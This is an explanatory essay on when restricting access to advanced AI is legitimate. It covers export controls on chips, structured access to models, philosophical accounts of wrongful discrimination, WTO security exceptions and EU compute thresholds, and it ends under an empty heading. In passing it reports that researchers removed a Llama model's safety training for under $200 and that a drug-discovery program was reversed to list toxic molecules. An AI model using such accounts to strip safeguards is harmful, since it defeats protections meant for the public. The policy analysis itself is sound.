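# Legitimate grounds for restricting who may develop and deploy advanced AI

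## What differential access is and where it is imposed

Differential access to artificial intelligence (AI) exists where rules or practices give some people, firms and countries more access than others to AI chips, AI models or the markets where companies sell them. On 7 April 2026, for example, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to offer it to the public. The security team at the bank JPMorganChase could use the model to look for weaknesses in the bank's systems. The other launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also had access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

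Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the admission of about 150 more organisations in June, says that Anthropic chose its partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. A reason offered for treating one actor differently from another is a *ground*. Governments and companies have offered other grounds, such as the buyer's nationality, the risk that a chip will be passed on to someone else, or the national interest in staying ahead. Some grounds may justify unequal access. Unequal treatment is arbitrary discrimination when no relevant difference between the parties supports it, or when it goes further than the difference supports.

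### Scarcity, price and general bans

Many people lack access to advanced AI although nobody has denied it to them. A university that cannot afford ten thousand chips cannot train a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time), even though no rule forbids it. This inequality may still be unjust, and a government may want to correct it with subsidised computing, but nobody has excluded the university, so there are no reasons for exclusion to examine.

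Price also keeps people out, though anyone who pays gets in. A launch in June 2026 shows the difference between price and restriction unusually clearly. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model and cost $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $50 per million of output, but their safeguards differ. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests and pass those about hacking, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Members of the public could not buy the version without these classifiers at any price. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that later versions kept this arrangement.

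A ban that applies to everyone is not differential access. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) separate how capable a system may become from who may obtain it, and propose a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 experienced something close to both a universal ban and differential access. After the launch, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to the two models, and Anthropic withdrew them. During the suspension, neither the bank's security team nor its customers had access. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval, which made access differential again.

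These things can be hard to tell apart. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects security limits, scarce computing and government involvement to compound one another, because serving each additional user of a frontier model takes scarce chips. He can imagine the United States giving American firms priority access to the output of American models. Although nobody chose the shortage in that case, ranking users by nationality is a decision, and those ranked last can ask what grounds justify it.

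### Chips, models and markets

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips that supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is a convenient point at which to restrict access. A chip is a physical object with finite capacity, and capacity that one user is using is unavailable to anyone else. Users must own chips or rent time on them from a cloud company, and whoever holds a chip can deny others access, for example by unplugging it. Supply is also concentrated. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Access to algorithms is much harder to restrict. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

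The main legal instrument for chips is export control, a law that requires a government licence, often with conditions attached, before an item or technology goes to foreign persons or places. The US rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 16,000. Officials now consider applications to ship certain chips to China and Macau case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), whereas they previously presumed refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and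 Macau*.

A trained model is a file of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and let users send requests through an interface. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this practice and set out a theory of it. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a system and its user, and it needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building another version of it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

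He also explains why a developer cannot get the same result by publishing most of a system and holding back a piece. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, by releasing the model without the last bit of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had a working chatbot, while the rest had one that produced nothing. An interface allows much finer distinctions. A developer can vet users, limit how many requests they send, open single capabilities to some of them, and vary how much of the system's internals they see. *Trusted access* schemes give vetted users a model, or some of its capabilities, withheld from the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside evaluators, from black-box (sending requests and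 reading the answers) through grey-box to white-box (examining the model's internals).

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. As a compromise, a developer can send copies only to selected people, but those copies can easily leak. Meta gave its language model LLaMA to researchers case by case in 2023, and the parameters had leaked a week later, according to *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023).

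Market restrictions shut out the supplier. A state can ban a company from selling its AI products on the state's territory, or refuse to buy them for its own ministries and armed forces. Either measure requires authority over the buyers, but not control over any chip or file. A refusal to buy leaves the supplier free to sell to everyone else, whereas a ban on sales also stops private customers from buying the products.

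These decisions are not equally easy to undo.

| What the recipient has | What the grantor can withdraw | What the grantor cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it has bought | Permission for further shipments | The chips already delivered, unless they contain a remote shut-off |
| Rented computing | The account | Models trained there and copied elsewhere |
| A model behind an interface | All access, or single capabilities | Answers already given, including any that served to train an imitation |
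| Published parameters | Nothing, for existing copies | Every copy, and every model derived from one |
| Permission to sell | Future sales and contracts | Know-how and revenue gained in the meantime |

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because it held the parameters. It could not have suspended an open-weight model, and the safeguards would have been weak as well: Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. A developer who keeps the parameters can therefore admit people and correct mistakes later, while one who publishes them must judge correctly beforehand. The drawback is that every business that relies on a hosted model can lose it overnight. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that control over chips may not last either, because countries could eventually produce their own.

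### Who restricts, and at what stage

States restrict access through licences and purchasing rules, and companies restrict it through their terms of service and choice of customers. Treaties would oblige states to restrict access on one another's behalf, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for certain chemicals. These roles overlap in practice. Anthropic chose the partners for Mythos Preview, but within a week The Star's *Wall Street banks try out Anthropic’s Mythos as US urges testing* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials were encouraging banks to use the model, and that large banks besides JPMorganChase had access or expected it soon.

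It also matters whether a rule restricts training a model or deploying and using one. Training takes an enormous amount of computing in one concentrated effort. This is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed, whereas TPP measures a chip's speed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to do that much work, but ten thousand of them running at full speed would need under twelve days. After training, a single copy of the model runs on a small fraction of this hardware.

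Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment cannot be enough for the most serious risks. Regulators would struggle to find every computer running a copy of a model, thieves may steal an unpublished model, and a model can do harm even inside the company that made it. Their argument supports oversight of training, but a reason to restrict use is not always a reason to restrict training. A hospital that wants help designing treatments has a good reason to use a model, but that doesn't show it could train one safely or guard the parameters against theft. A developer with poor security may be unfit to hold a frontier model, but its staff could use another developer's model through an interface without adding to the risk of theft. Chip controls also cover only some activities, since they affect training and very large deployments but do little to stop one person from running a published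 model on modest hardware.

### The presumption against restriction

Restrictions need grounds because access is valuable. Even Toh and Jain, who would keep frontier parameters unpublished, list several benefits of open weights: private use on people's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent audits, and less dependence on a few providers. In the early 2020s companies usually made this case in the name of "democratising AI", a phrase that Seger and colleagues found covered four different aims. Democratising *use* means making AI easier for many people to use, and democratising *development* means helping more people take part in designing and building it. Democratising *profits* means spreading the wealth that AI creates. Democratising *governance* means giving the people whom AI affects influence over decisions about its use, development and profits.

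The aims can conflict. If the public prefers to restrict some systems, following its wishes will mean less democratic development. Sharing the benefits also does not always require sharing the tool. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from operating a drug discovery model, which someone could use to find poisons, but everyone can gain from the medicines. Seger and colleagues therefore give governance precedence over the other three aims and deny that wide access is good in itself. This weakens the slogan more than the presumption, because a restriction has democratic backing only if the affected people had a say, and an electorate that votes to keep a model from foreigners has not consulted the people it excludes.

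Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, asked what it would take to overcome the presumption. They had in mind fake images, automated fraud and toxin design, well before any model with the skills of Mythos. In their view restrictions on capabilities, including on who may have them, are warranted when interventions at later stages (catching the output, punishing the offender) are insufficient, when the potential harm is high, and when there is a targeted way to intervene. They expressed the balance, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, as a product:

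Value ratio × Targetedness ratio

The value ratio is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the legitimate uses. The targetedness ratio is the intervention's proportional effect on misuse divided by its proportional effect on legitimate use. One sentence of the paper inverts this second ratio, but the equation and the rest of the argument require the definition given here. Suppose there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is then 0.5. If a filter stops 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses, the targetedness ratio is 40 and the product of the two ratios is 20, so the filter prevents twenty times as much harm as it destroys value. If a filter stopped half of both, the product would be 0.5 and society would be better off without the filter.

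Anderljung and Hazell used toxin design as one of their test cases. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in MegaSyn, a program for finding drugs, and within hours had used an old laptop to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell proposed offering such programs only through an interface that blocks highly toxic results, with an approval process for scientists who work on countermeasures. They conceded that a determined person could train a substitute, but thought this form of differential access was still justified because it would reduce the number of people able to do harm. Their conditions concern misuse, which they define as intentional, so restricting access to prevent accidents, or to keep one country ahead of another, needs a different justification.

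## When unequal treatment is arbitrary

The usual starting point for judging unequal treatment is the maxim "treat like cases alike", which goes back to Aristotle. In *A Treatise on Government* (better known as the *Politics*), he reported the common opinion that equals ought to receive equal shares, but added that we have to know how to determine who is equal. People differ in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with the good being distributed. In Aristotle's example, the best flute should go to the best player, even if he is ugly and his family is obscure, because coming from a better family does not make someone play better.

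In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he put the idea as an equation, in a passage that Lee (2006), in *Aristotle on Distributive Justice*, reproduces. A just distribution involves at least two people and two shares, and the ratio between the people equals the ratio between the shares:

A / B = C / D

Here A and B are the merits of two people, and C and D are what they receive. If one person has twice the merit of the other, that person should receive twice as much. The equation can't be applied until someone decides what counts as merit, and Aristotle noted that people disagree about this. Supporters of aristocracy, for instance, say it is excellence.

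The choice of partners for Mythos Preview shows that two rankings can both treat like cases alike and still put different organisations first, depending on the aim. Anthropic favoured organisations whose code very many people depend on. If the aim is to protect as many people as possible, reach is a relevant difference, and the maker of an operating system comes before a rural hospital. If the aim is to help those least able to defend themselves, the hospital comes first.

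In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that the maxim that like cases should be treated alike is almost empty. Any two things share some properties and differ in others, so without a criterion of likeness the maxim is "a largely useless tautology". In *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) disagree. They formalised the maxim and derived Aristotle's proportionality from it, which they take to prove that it has content. However, they also found that it decides far more cases than anyone would want. Neither view gives a regulator a usable test, because somebody still has to name a relevant difference and defend it.

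A property can be relevant to a rule's aim and still not justify unequal treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a restaurant owner whose customers are racists. He will lose money if he hires staff of a certain race, so race is relevant to his aim of making a profit, but refusing to hire them is still discriminatory. A rule can therefore fail because the property it uses is irrelevant to the aim, or because the aim does not justify using that property.

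### Three accounts of wrongful discrimination

Discrimination in the generic sense means putting someone at a disadvantage because of a trait, which is often harmless. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) considers only group discrimination morally suspect. Group discrimination means treating people differently because they belong to different socially salient groups. A group is socially salient if membership affects how people deal with one another in many areas of life. Nationality, unlike eye colour, is socially salient because it affects where people may live, work and travel.

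Philosophers disagree about what makes wrongful group discrimination wrong. Suppose a developer lets a hospital's security staff use a model that finds software flaws, but refuses one engineer because she holds a foreign passport. She is as competent and honest as her colleagues.

Benjamin Eidelson thinks the wrong lies in the reasoning behind the decision. To respect someone as an equal, he says, we must try to find out what her interests are and give them the same weight as other people's, unless we have a good reason not to. We can fail at this without being hostile. The developer disrespects the engineer if it never considers what she and her patients stand to lose, or if it counts their loss for less because she is foreign. It does not disrespect her if it gives the loss full weight and refuses because her government could force her to hand over what she learns.

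This leaves open whether a state may favour its own citizens. Eidelson objects to partiality only where it lacks a justification, and many people think that citizens who share laws and taxes owe one another more than they owe outsiders. That might justify spending public money on citizens first, but it less obviously justifies stopping a foreigner from buying something with her own money.

Critics of Eidelson's account also doubt that the reasoning behind an act can make it wrong. Two officials could sign identical refusals with identical effects, one after careful thought and the other out of contempt. T. M. Scanlon argues that a person's reasons usually affect how we should judge the person, not whether the act was permissible. Saving a drowning man in the hope of a reward, for example, is still permissible. Larry Alexander concludes that disrespect cannot make discrimination wrong, but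 Scanlon makes an exception for discrimination. Even if Scanlon is right about the exception, Eidelson's account is hard to apply to export controls, because many officials write them and an excluded buyer seldom learns how they reasoned.

Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans, whatever the intent behind it. Whether an act demeans depends on what it publicly expresses, given the history of the trait, and on whether the person doing it has power over the victim. An American developer that turned away a Norwegian engineer would hardly demean her, but turning away a Chinese engineer might be demeaning, because the United States barred Chinese labourers from immigrating in 1882 and kept Chinese exclusion in force for decades. A rule that excluded every foreigner might also express something different from a list of suspect countries, even if the Chinese engineer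 lost the same access under both.

Eidelson objects that social meaning has no moral weight of its own. The encyclopedia's example is a tourist who utters a slur because he doesn't know the local conventions. If nobody suffers and he is not at fault for his ignorance, it is hard to say what was wrong with uttering it. If somebody does suffer, the harm explains why it was wrong. Andrea Sangiovanni replies that some harms exist only because of the meaning. A woman whose employer holds her sex against her loses recognition of who she is, which she would not lose if the employer instead held the number of syllables in her surname against her.

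Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's own account is based on harm. He gives extra weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off, and he counts the cumulative effect of many small acts. On this account, refusing an engineer from a poor country is worse than refusing one from Switzerland, particularly if visa offices, universities and employers turn her away too. His account and Hellman's can give different results. Excluding the nationals of a rich and respected country may cause large losses without demeaning anyone, while a rule against the nationals of a despised country may demean people who had no wish to use the model.

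If an employer dismisses a woman because he dislikes women, but hides his motive, and she soon finds a better-paid job, most people think he wronged her even though she ended up better off. The encyclopedia distinguishes local disadvantage, a setback in one part of life, from global disadvantage, a setback overall. A company that cannot buy foreign chips, designs its own and grows rich has suffered only a local disadvantage. If only global harm makes discrimination wrong, the company has no complaint in hindsight, though it had one when it was refused the chips if global harm looked likely then. Other critics say that a single person adds too little to a social pattern to be responsible for it, and that justice governs institutions rather than private conduct. Neither point helps a government defend an export control, because a government is an institution and its controls can affect a whole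 industry at once.

Sophia Moreau thinks that discrimination can wrong people in several ways. It can place a group below others in society, make people always keep a trait in mind when they choose what to do, or deny them a basic good, which a person needs to be, and be seen as, a full and equal participant in society. Most people can still take part in society without a frontier model. If schools and employers came to assume that everyone had one, denying people access would become a more serious wrong on Moreau's account, even if the rule and the reasons for it stayed the same.

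### Rules that misjudge individuals

The developer in the example knew that the engineer was honest. Usually nobody knows this, so a rule must rely on a proxy, an easily observed property that stands in for the one that matters. Schauer has defended this practice at length. In the 1980s many American municipalities banned pit bulls after a series of attacks, and owners protested that the bans stigmatised good-natured dogs for the behaviour of a vicious few. The Harvard Gazette (2003) reported that Schauer thought it reasonable to single out the breed. According to Humane Society figures in Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad*, pit bulls made up only 1% of the country's dogs but were responsible for 20 of the 28 fatal dog attacks on record from 1983 to 1987.

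By those numbers, a pit bull was about 250 times as likely as another dog to be involved in a death (20/1 divided by 8/99 is 247.5). Yet nearly every dog the bans covered was harmless. If the country had half a million pit bulls, 20 deaths in five years would be one for every 25,000 of them. A proxy can therefore be a strong predictor of harm and still be wrong about almost everyone it excludes. Whether such a ban is reasonable depends on how bad the rare event is, what the owners lose, and whether anyone could identify the dangerous dogs in advance.

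*Generalizing Disability*, a review of Schauer's book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, summarises him as claiming that classification is inevitable and can be desirable. His essay on the maxim explains part of the appeal. Rules treat unlike cases alike on purpose. A pass/fail course gives the same mark to a brilliant student and one who barely passed, and courts that follow precedent ignore even relevant differences between cases for the sake of stability, predictability and restraint on the judge. US chip rules work in the same way. An exporter can look up whether a chip falls below the TPP limit, and an official who favours one buyer cannot change the answer. But the rule groups a chip just under the limit with much weaker ones, and separates it from a nearly identical chip just above.

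This defence is harder to accept for people because, unlike dogs, they mind being classed with killers. Some European football stadiums considered refusing all English spectators because a small minority of them were violent. A peaceful supporter would miss the match and also be treated as a hooligan. A stadium has an alternative if it can check names against a list of known offenders. Individual assessment is sometimes practical with AI too, as Anthropic showed when it selected its partners one by one. Where such assessment is practical and affordable, the case for a cruder proxy is weaker.

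The distribution of errors matters as well as their number. Imagine two rules that each wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 honest applicants. The first refuses people for incomplete paperwork, so different people are affected each year and they can fix the problem. The second refuses people because of where they were born, so the same people are refused every time, and probably elsewhere too. Anyone who shares Lippert-Rasmussen's concern with cumulative harm has a reason to prefer the first rule.

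A rule can also exclude a group that it doesn't mention. The encyclopedia's example is an employer who dismisses everyone under 5 feet 10 inches, which removes far more women than men. Philosophers call this *indirect discrimination*. A developer that admitted only people with a US security clearance would similarly exclude almost all foreigners, since clearances are generally reserved for citizens. Whether that is justified still depends on whether a clearance predicts safe use, even though the rule doesn't mention nationality.

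### From persons to firms and states

These accounts concern people, whereas many AI restrictions apply to companies or whole countries. A company does not have moral worth equal to a person's, so it makes little sense to accuse anyone of denying it. But its employees, customers and owners do have such worth, and Eidelson's account still applies if an official ignores what they stand to lose. Lippert-Rasmussen's harm-based account also applies through the people affected. Because it gives priority to the badly off, it gives little weight to the losses of a blocked company's shareholders if they are rich, but great weight to the losses of patients if the company also serves clinics in a poor country.

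States are a harder case because they represent people and also act on their own account. If a government has broken a treaty, that is good evidence about what the government will do, weaker evidence about a company based in its country, and weaker still about an engineer who emigrated at the age of six. The strength of the evidence depends on how much control the government has over the company or the engineer. A rule based on inferring citizens' trustworthiness from their state's conduct needs evidence for each step of the inference.

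Equality between states also rests on what states have promised one another, which the philosophy of discrimination doesn't cover. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that shuts out another member's companies may have broken an agreement even if it has demeaned nobody and harmed no poor people. The legal tests therefore fit companies and states better than the moral accounts do, but they apply only to what the parties agreed to protect.

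### Discrimination and security in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's core treaty on goods, limits how far members may restrict trade. Article XX permits exceptions for listed aims such as protecting health or conserving natural resources. Its opening clause forbids members to use such measures as a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" or as a disguised restriction on trade. The clause makes prevailing conditions the test of whether countries are alike, a test that Aristotle's maxim does not provide.

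The leading case is *US – Shrimp*, which the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 1998. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as American law required. The Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but found that the United States had applied it in an arbitrary and unjustifiable way. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, whatever the local conditions. They had refused even shrimp caught with approved turtle-saving equipment if the exporting country was not certified. They had also negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries, and had given those they refused no hearing or written reasons. The United States then made its requirements more flexible, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised measure.

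States seldom defend export controls under Article XX, because Article XXI has a separate security exception. It allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, to arms and other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or to a "war or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments disputed whether the words "which it considers" let the invoking state decide the whole matter itself. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note, identifies the 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia as the first in which a WTO panel discussed the exception.

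*Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel report, concerned Russia's ban on lorries and trains from Ukraine crossing the two countries' border on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. They had to enter through Belarus instead, with seals and registration cards, and some goods could not pass without special permission. Russia invoked the emergency exception and argued that the panel had no power to review that defence. The United States, a third party, argued that the matter was unsuitable for adjudication. The panel rejected both arguments and reviewed the defence in three steps.

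First, the panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and found that the conflict with Ukraine qualified. Second, it considered Russia's essential security interests. A state may largely define these for itself, but they must concern the basic functions of protecting its territory and people and keeping order. It must also invoke them in good faith, and may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state must explain its security interests. Third, the measures had to be plausible as protection for those interests, meaning only that they could not be too remote from the emergency. Russia could then judge for itself whether they were necessary.

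Russia won, though the panel added that in normal times Ukraine would have had a good initial case that the restrictions broke the GATT's rules on transit. The panel did not look for a milder alternative, which it would have done if it had been judging necessity under Article XX.

This standard is easy to meet. Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union, and the panel agreed that they were an immediate response to it. But Ukraine's turn towards the EU was closely connected to the emergency, so the commercial motive did not defeat the security defence. *Separating the Political from the Economic* criticises the outcome and finds obvious economic motives for the restrictions. When the exception was being drafted in 1947, the American delegate warned that making it too broad would let countries pass off commercial measures as security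 measures.

The provision on military supplies could cover controls on chips bound for a weapons laboratory, but it is a stretch to apply it to chips for a company that recommends videos. Controls on sales to such a company would have to rely on the emergency provision. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a blog post, considered how the new standard would apply to American tariffs imposed on security grounds. It suggested that any of several US military operations abroad might count as an emergency, but that the United States would probably struggle to connect them with the tariffs. The connection should be easier to make for advanced chips, which armed forces can use directly, though an emergency far from armed conflict would still require a detailed explanation.

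China has brought the question to the WTO without getting an answer. In December 2022 it requested consultations (DS615) over the chip controls that the United States had adopted that October. The Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* quotes the Chinese commerce ministry's complaint that the controls "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains". According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China relied, among other provisions, on Article I:1 of the GATT, which requires equal treatment of like goods whichever WTO member they are bound for, and on Article XI:1, which generally prohibits export restrictions other than duties and charges. It also invoked the duties in Article X to publish trade rules and administer them impartially.

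Russia asked to join the consultations, but according to the Taipei Times (2023), the United States refused in February 2023 because of the invasion of Ukraine. That reply and another to Taiwan are the last entries in USTR's record, which in January 2026 still gave the status as "Pending" and listed no panel. Even a victory might do China little good, because a losing party can stall a ruling by appealing. The Appellate Body has lacked the members to decide appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments.

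### Reasons and proportion in US and European law

American administrative law focuses on the agency's reasoning. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this test to a regulator that had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The regulator had concluded that automatic belts would do little good because drivers would detach them. The Court held that this did not explain why the regulator had also stopped requiring airbags. An agency must examine the relevant evidence, consider obvious alternatives and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice.

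A regulator that barred a class of AI developers without evidence would be vulnerable under this well-developed test. But a company refused a chip licence can rarely use the test, even though export controls are one of the main American instruments for restricting access to AI. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from this form of review.

European courts look more directly at the balance between a measure and its aim. In *Fedesa* (1990), producers of veterinary medicines challenged a European ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The Court of Justice stated the test of *proportionality*. A measure must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, the authorities must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. But the court upheld the ban because, in a field that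 calls for political choices, it would strike down only manifestly inappropriate measures.

Differences in treatment based on nationality face stricter scrutiny under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the EU. Article 14, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on grounds such as "national or social origin" or "other status". In *Gaygusuz v. Austria* (1996), Austria had refused a Turkish worker emergency assistance because he was not Austrian, although he had paid into its unemployment insurance scheme. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation and held that only very weighty reasons could justify a difference based exclusively on nationality. However, an applicant must connect the complaint with another Convention right, such as property, and the Convention contains no right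 to buy a chip or use a model.

### Five questions

The following five questions combine the philosophical accounts with the legal tests, though no court applies them in this form. A restriction that fails either of the first two is arbitrary, however mild it is. The other three are matters of degree, and a graver danger can justify a rule that makes more mistakes.

1. *Is the aim one that may be pursued?* The restaurant owner had a property that served his aim, and it did not excuse him. A government that excludes a foreign supplier to protect domestic companies has to defend protectionism, and cannot borrow the justification for a security measure.

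2. *Does the property bear on the aim?* If a developer fears that thieves will steal a model, it has reason to ask how well a customer guards its computers. The customer's annual revenue matters only if revenue predicts security, just as good birth would matter only if it improved flute playing.

3. *How often does the proxy err, and against whom?* Both kinds of error count: the harmless applicants whom the rule excludes and the dangerous ones whom it admits. A moderate error rate may be tolerable if the mistakes are scattered, and intolerable if they always fall on a group that other institutions also turn away.

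4. *Would a less exclusionary rule do?* American officials could have admitted shrimp caught with turtle-saving equipment without certifying the whole country. A developer can similarly offer a model with its most dangerous capabilities blocked, or monitor its use, before refusing a customer altogether. The milder rule has to achieve the aim about as well, so monitoring is no substitute where a single misuse would be catastrophic.

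5. *Can the excluded party learn the reason and change its standing?* Notice and a route of appeal let a hospital correct a false record, and a published security standard gives it something to meet. An engineer cannot change where she was born. A rule that relies on birthplace therefore has no value as an incentive for her, and its whole justification must come from how well birthplace predicts the danger.

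## The danger of the model itself

When a developer withholds a model because of what the model can do, an engineer's birthplace need not come into the decision. The argument for withholding it has four premises:

1. Some models enable people to do grave harm that they could not otherwise do, or could do only with far more skill, time or money.
2. Wide access to such a model makes that harm more likely.
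3. Restricting access makes it less likely.
4. The harm that the restriction prevents is greater than the legitimate value it destroys.

If all four hold, developers and governments have a good reason to restrict access to the model. Tests can help settle whether a model is dangerous in this sense. It is less clear that wide access makes harm more likely, because it also equips defenders. As Anderljung and Hazell point out, a company can use the same AI as its attackers to find flaws in its own code, and could in principle fix them all. Nobody can patch the human body against a new toxin in the same way. The argument therefore supports a lasting restriction for toxin design, but for hacking it mainly supports giving defenders a head start, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

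Restriction also achieves little if attackers can get something similar elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in its internal 2025 evaluations. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's prices for a long attempt at a simulated attack: about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If they do so at a similar pace, withholding a model delays attackers' access to similar capabilities by several months. That delay is useful mainly if banks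 and hospitals use it to repair their systems.

It is easy to weigh the harm against the value of a program like DeepNude, which removed the clothes from photographs of people. Anderljung and Hazell would welcome restrictions that made such a program worthless. General-purpose models are harder to judge, because someone who asks for the most effective way to hack a network may be a thief or the network's security officer, and the developer often cannot tell which.

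### Is the ground neutral?

The danger of a model, taken alone, is a reason to keep it from everybody, though the developer's own staff usually keep their access. JPMorganChase received Mythos Preview, which a small hospital could not get. The model was equally capable in both places, so the reason for admitting the bank had to be something about the bank. Danger explains why Anthropic limited access to chosen users, but not how it chose them. This ground looks neutral because it concerns the model and not the applicant, but an official who cites only the model's danger has not explained why one applicant was admitted and another refused.

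Someone also has to decide which harms count. Anderljung and Hazell concede that misuse is a contentious and political concept, and try to keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as misuse. Governments disagree even about serious cases. The United States counts China's use of AI for domestic surveillance as misuse, and the Chinese government presumably does not. Two impartial regulators could therefore restrict different models as "dangerous".

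A model's danger has one advantage over birthplace as a ground for restriction, because a developer can make a model safer to sell, as Anthropic did with the classifiers in Fable 5. If a model is restricted because it is dangerous, the restriction should end once the developer removes the danger, and the developer can fairly demand this.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

A rule about dangerous models needs a threshold, and the simplest measure is the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk starting at 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, providers of general-purpose models below this threshold must document them and comply with copyright law, while those above it must also assess risks, test for dangerous capabilities, secure their models against attack and report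 serious incidents to the European Commission. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

American legislators have set their threshold ten times higher. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act uses the same number. A developer that trains a model above it must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers whose revenue is also above a set level have further duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. None of these laws stops anyone from training or using a model merely because it exceeds the threshold, although some proposed treaties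 would cap training at a similar number.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each training token. It uses about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Meta's Llama 3 405B is about this size, and Digital Magazin reports that the Austrian regulator RTR estimates its training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

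But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model as capable as the one in the example would drop below the European line after about fourteen months. After two years, it would need only a ninth of the compute, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Estimates of the real rate vary widely, and the result depends heavily on them. If efficiency only doubles each year, the model needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, just below the line. If it improves by 50% each year, the model needs 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the presumption still applies.

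### The dispute over compute thresholds

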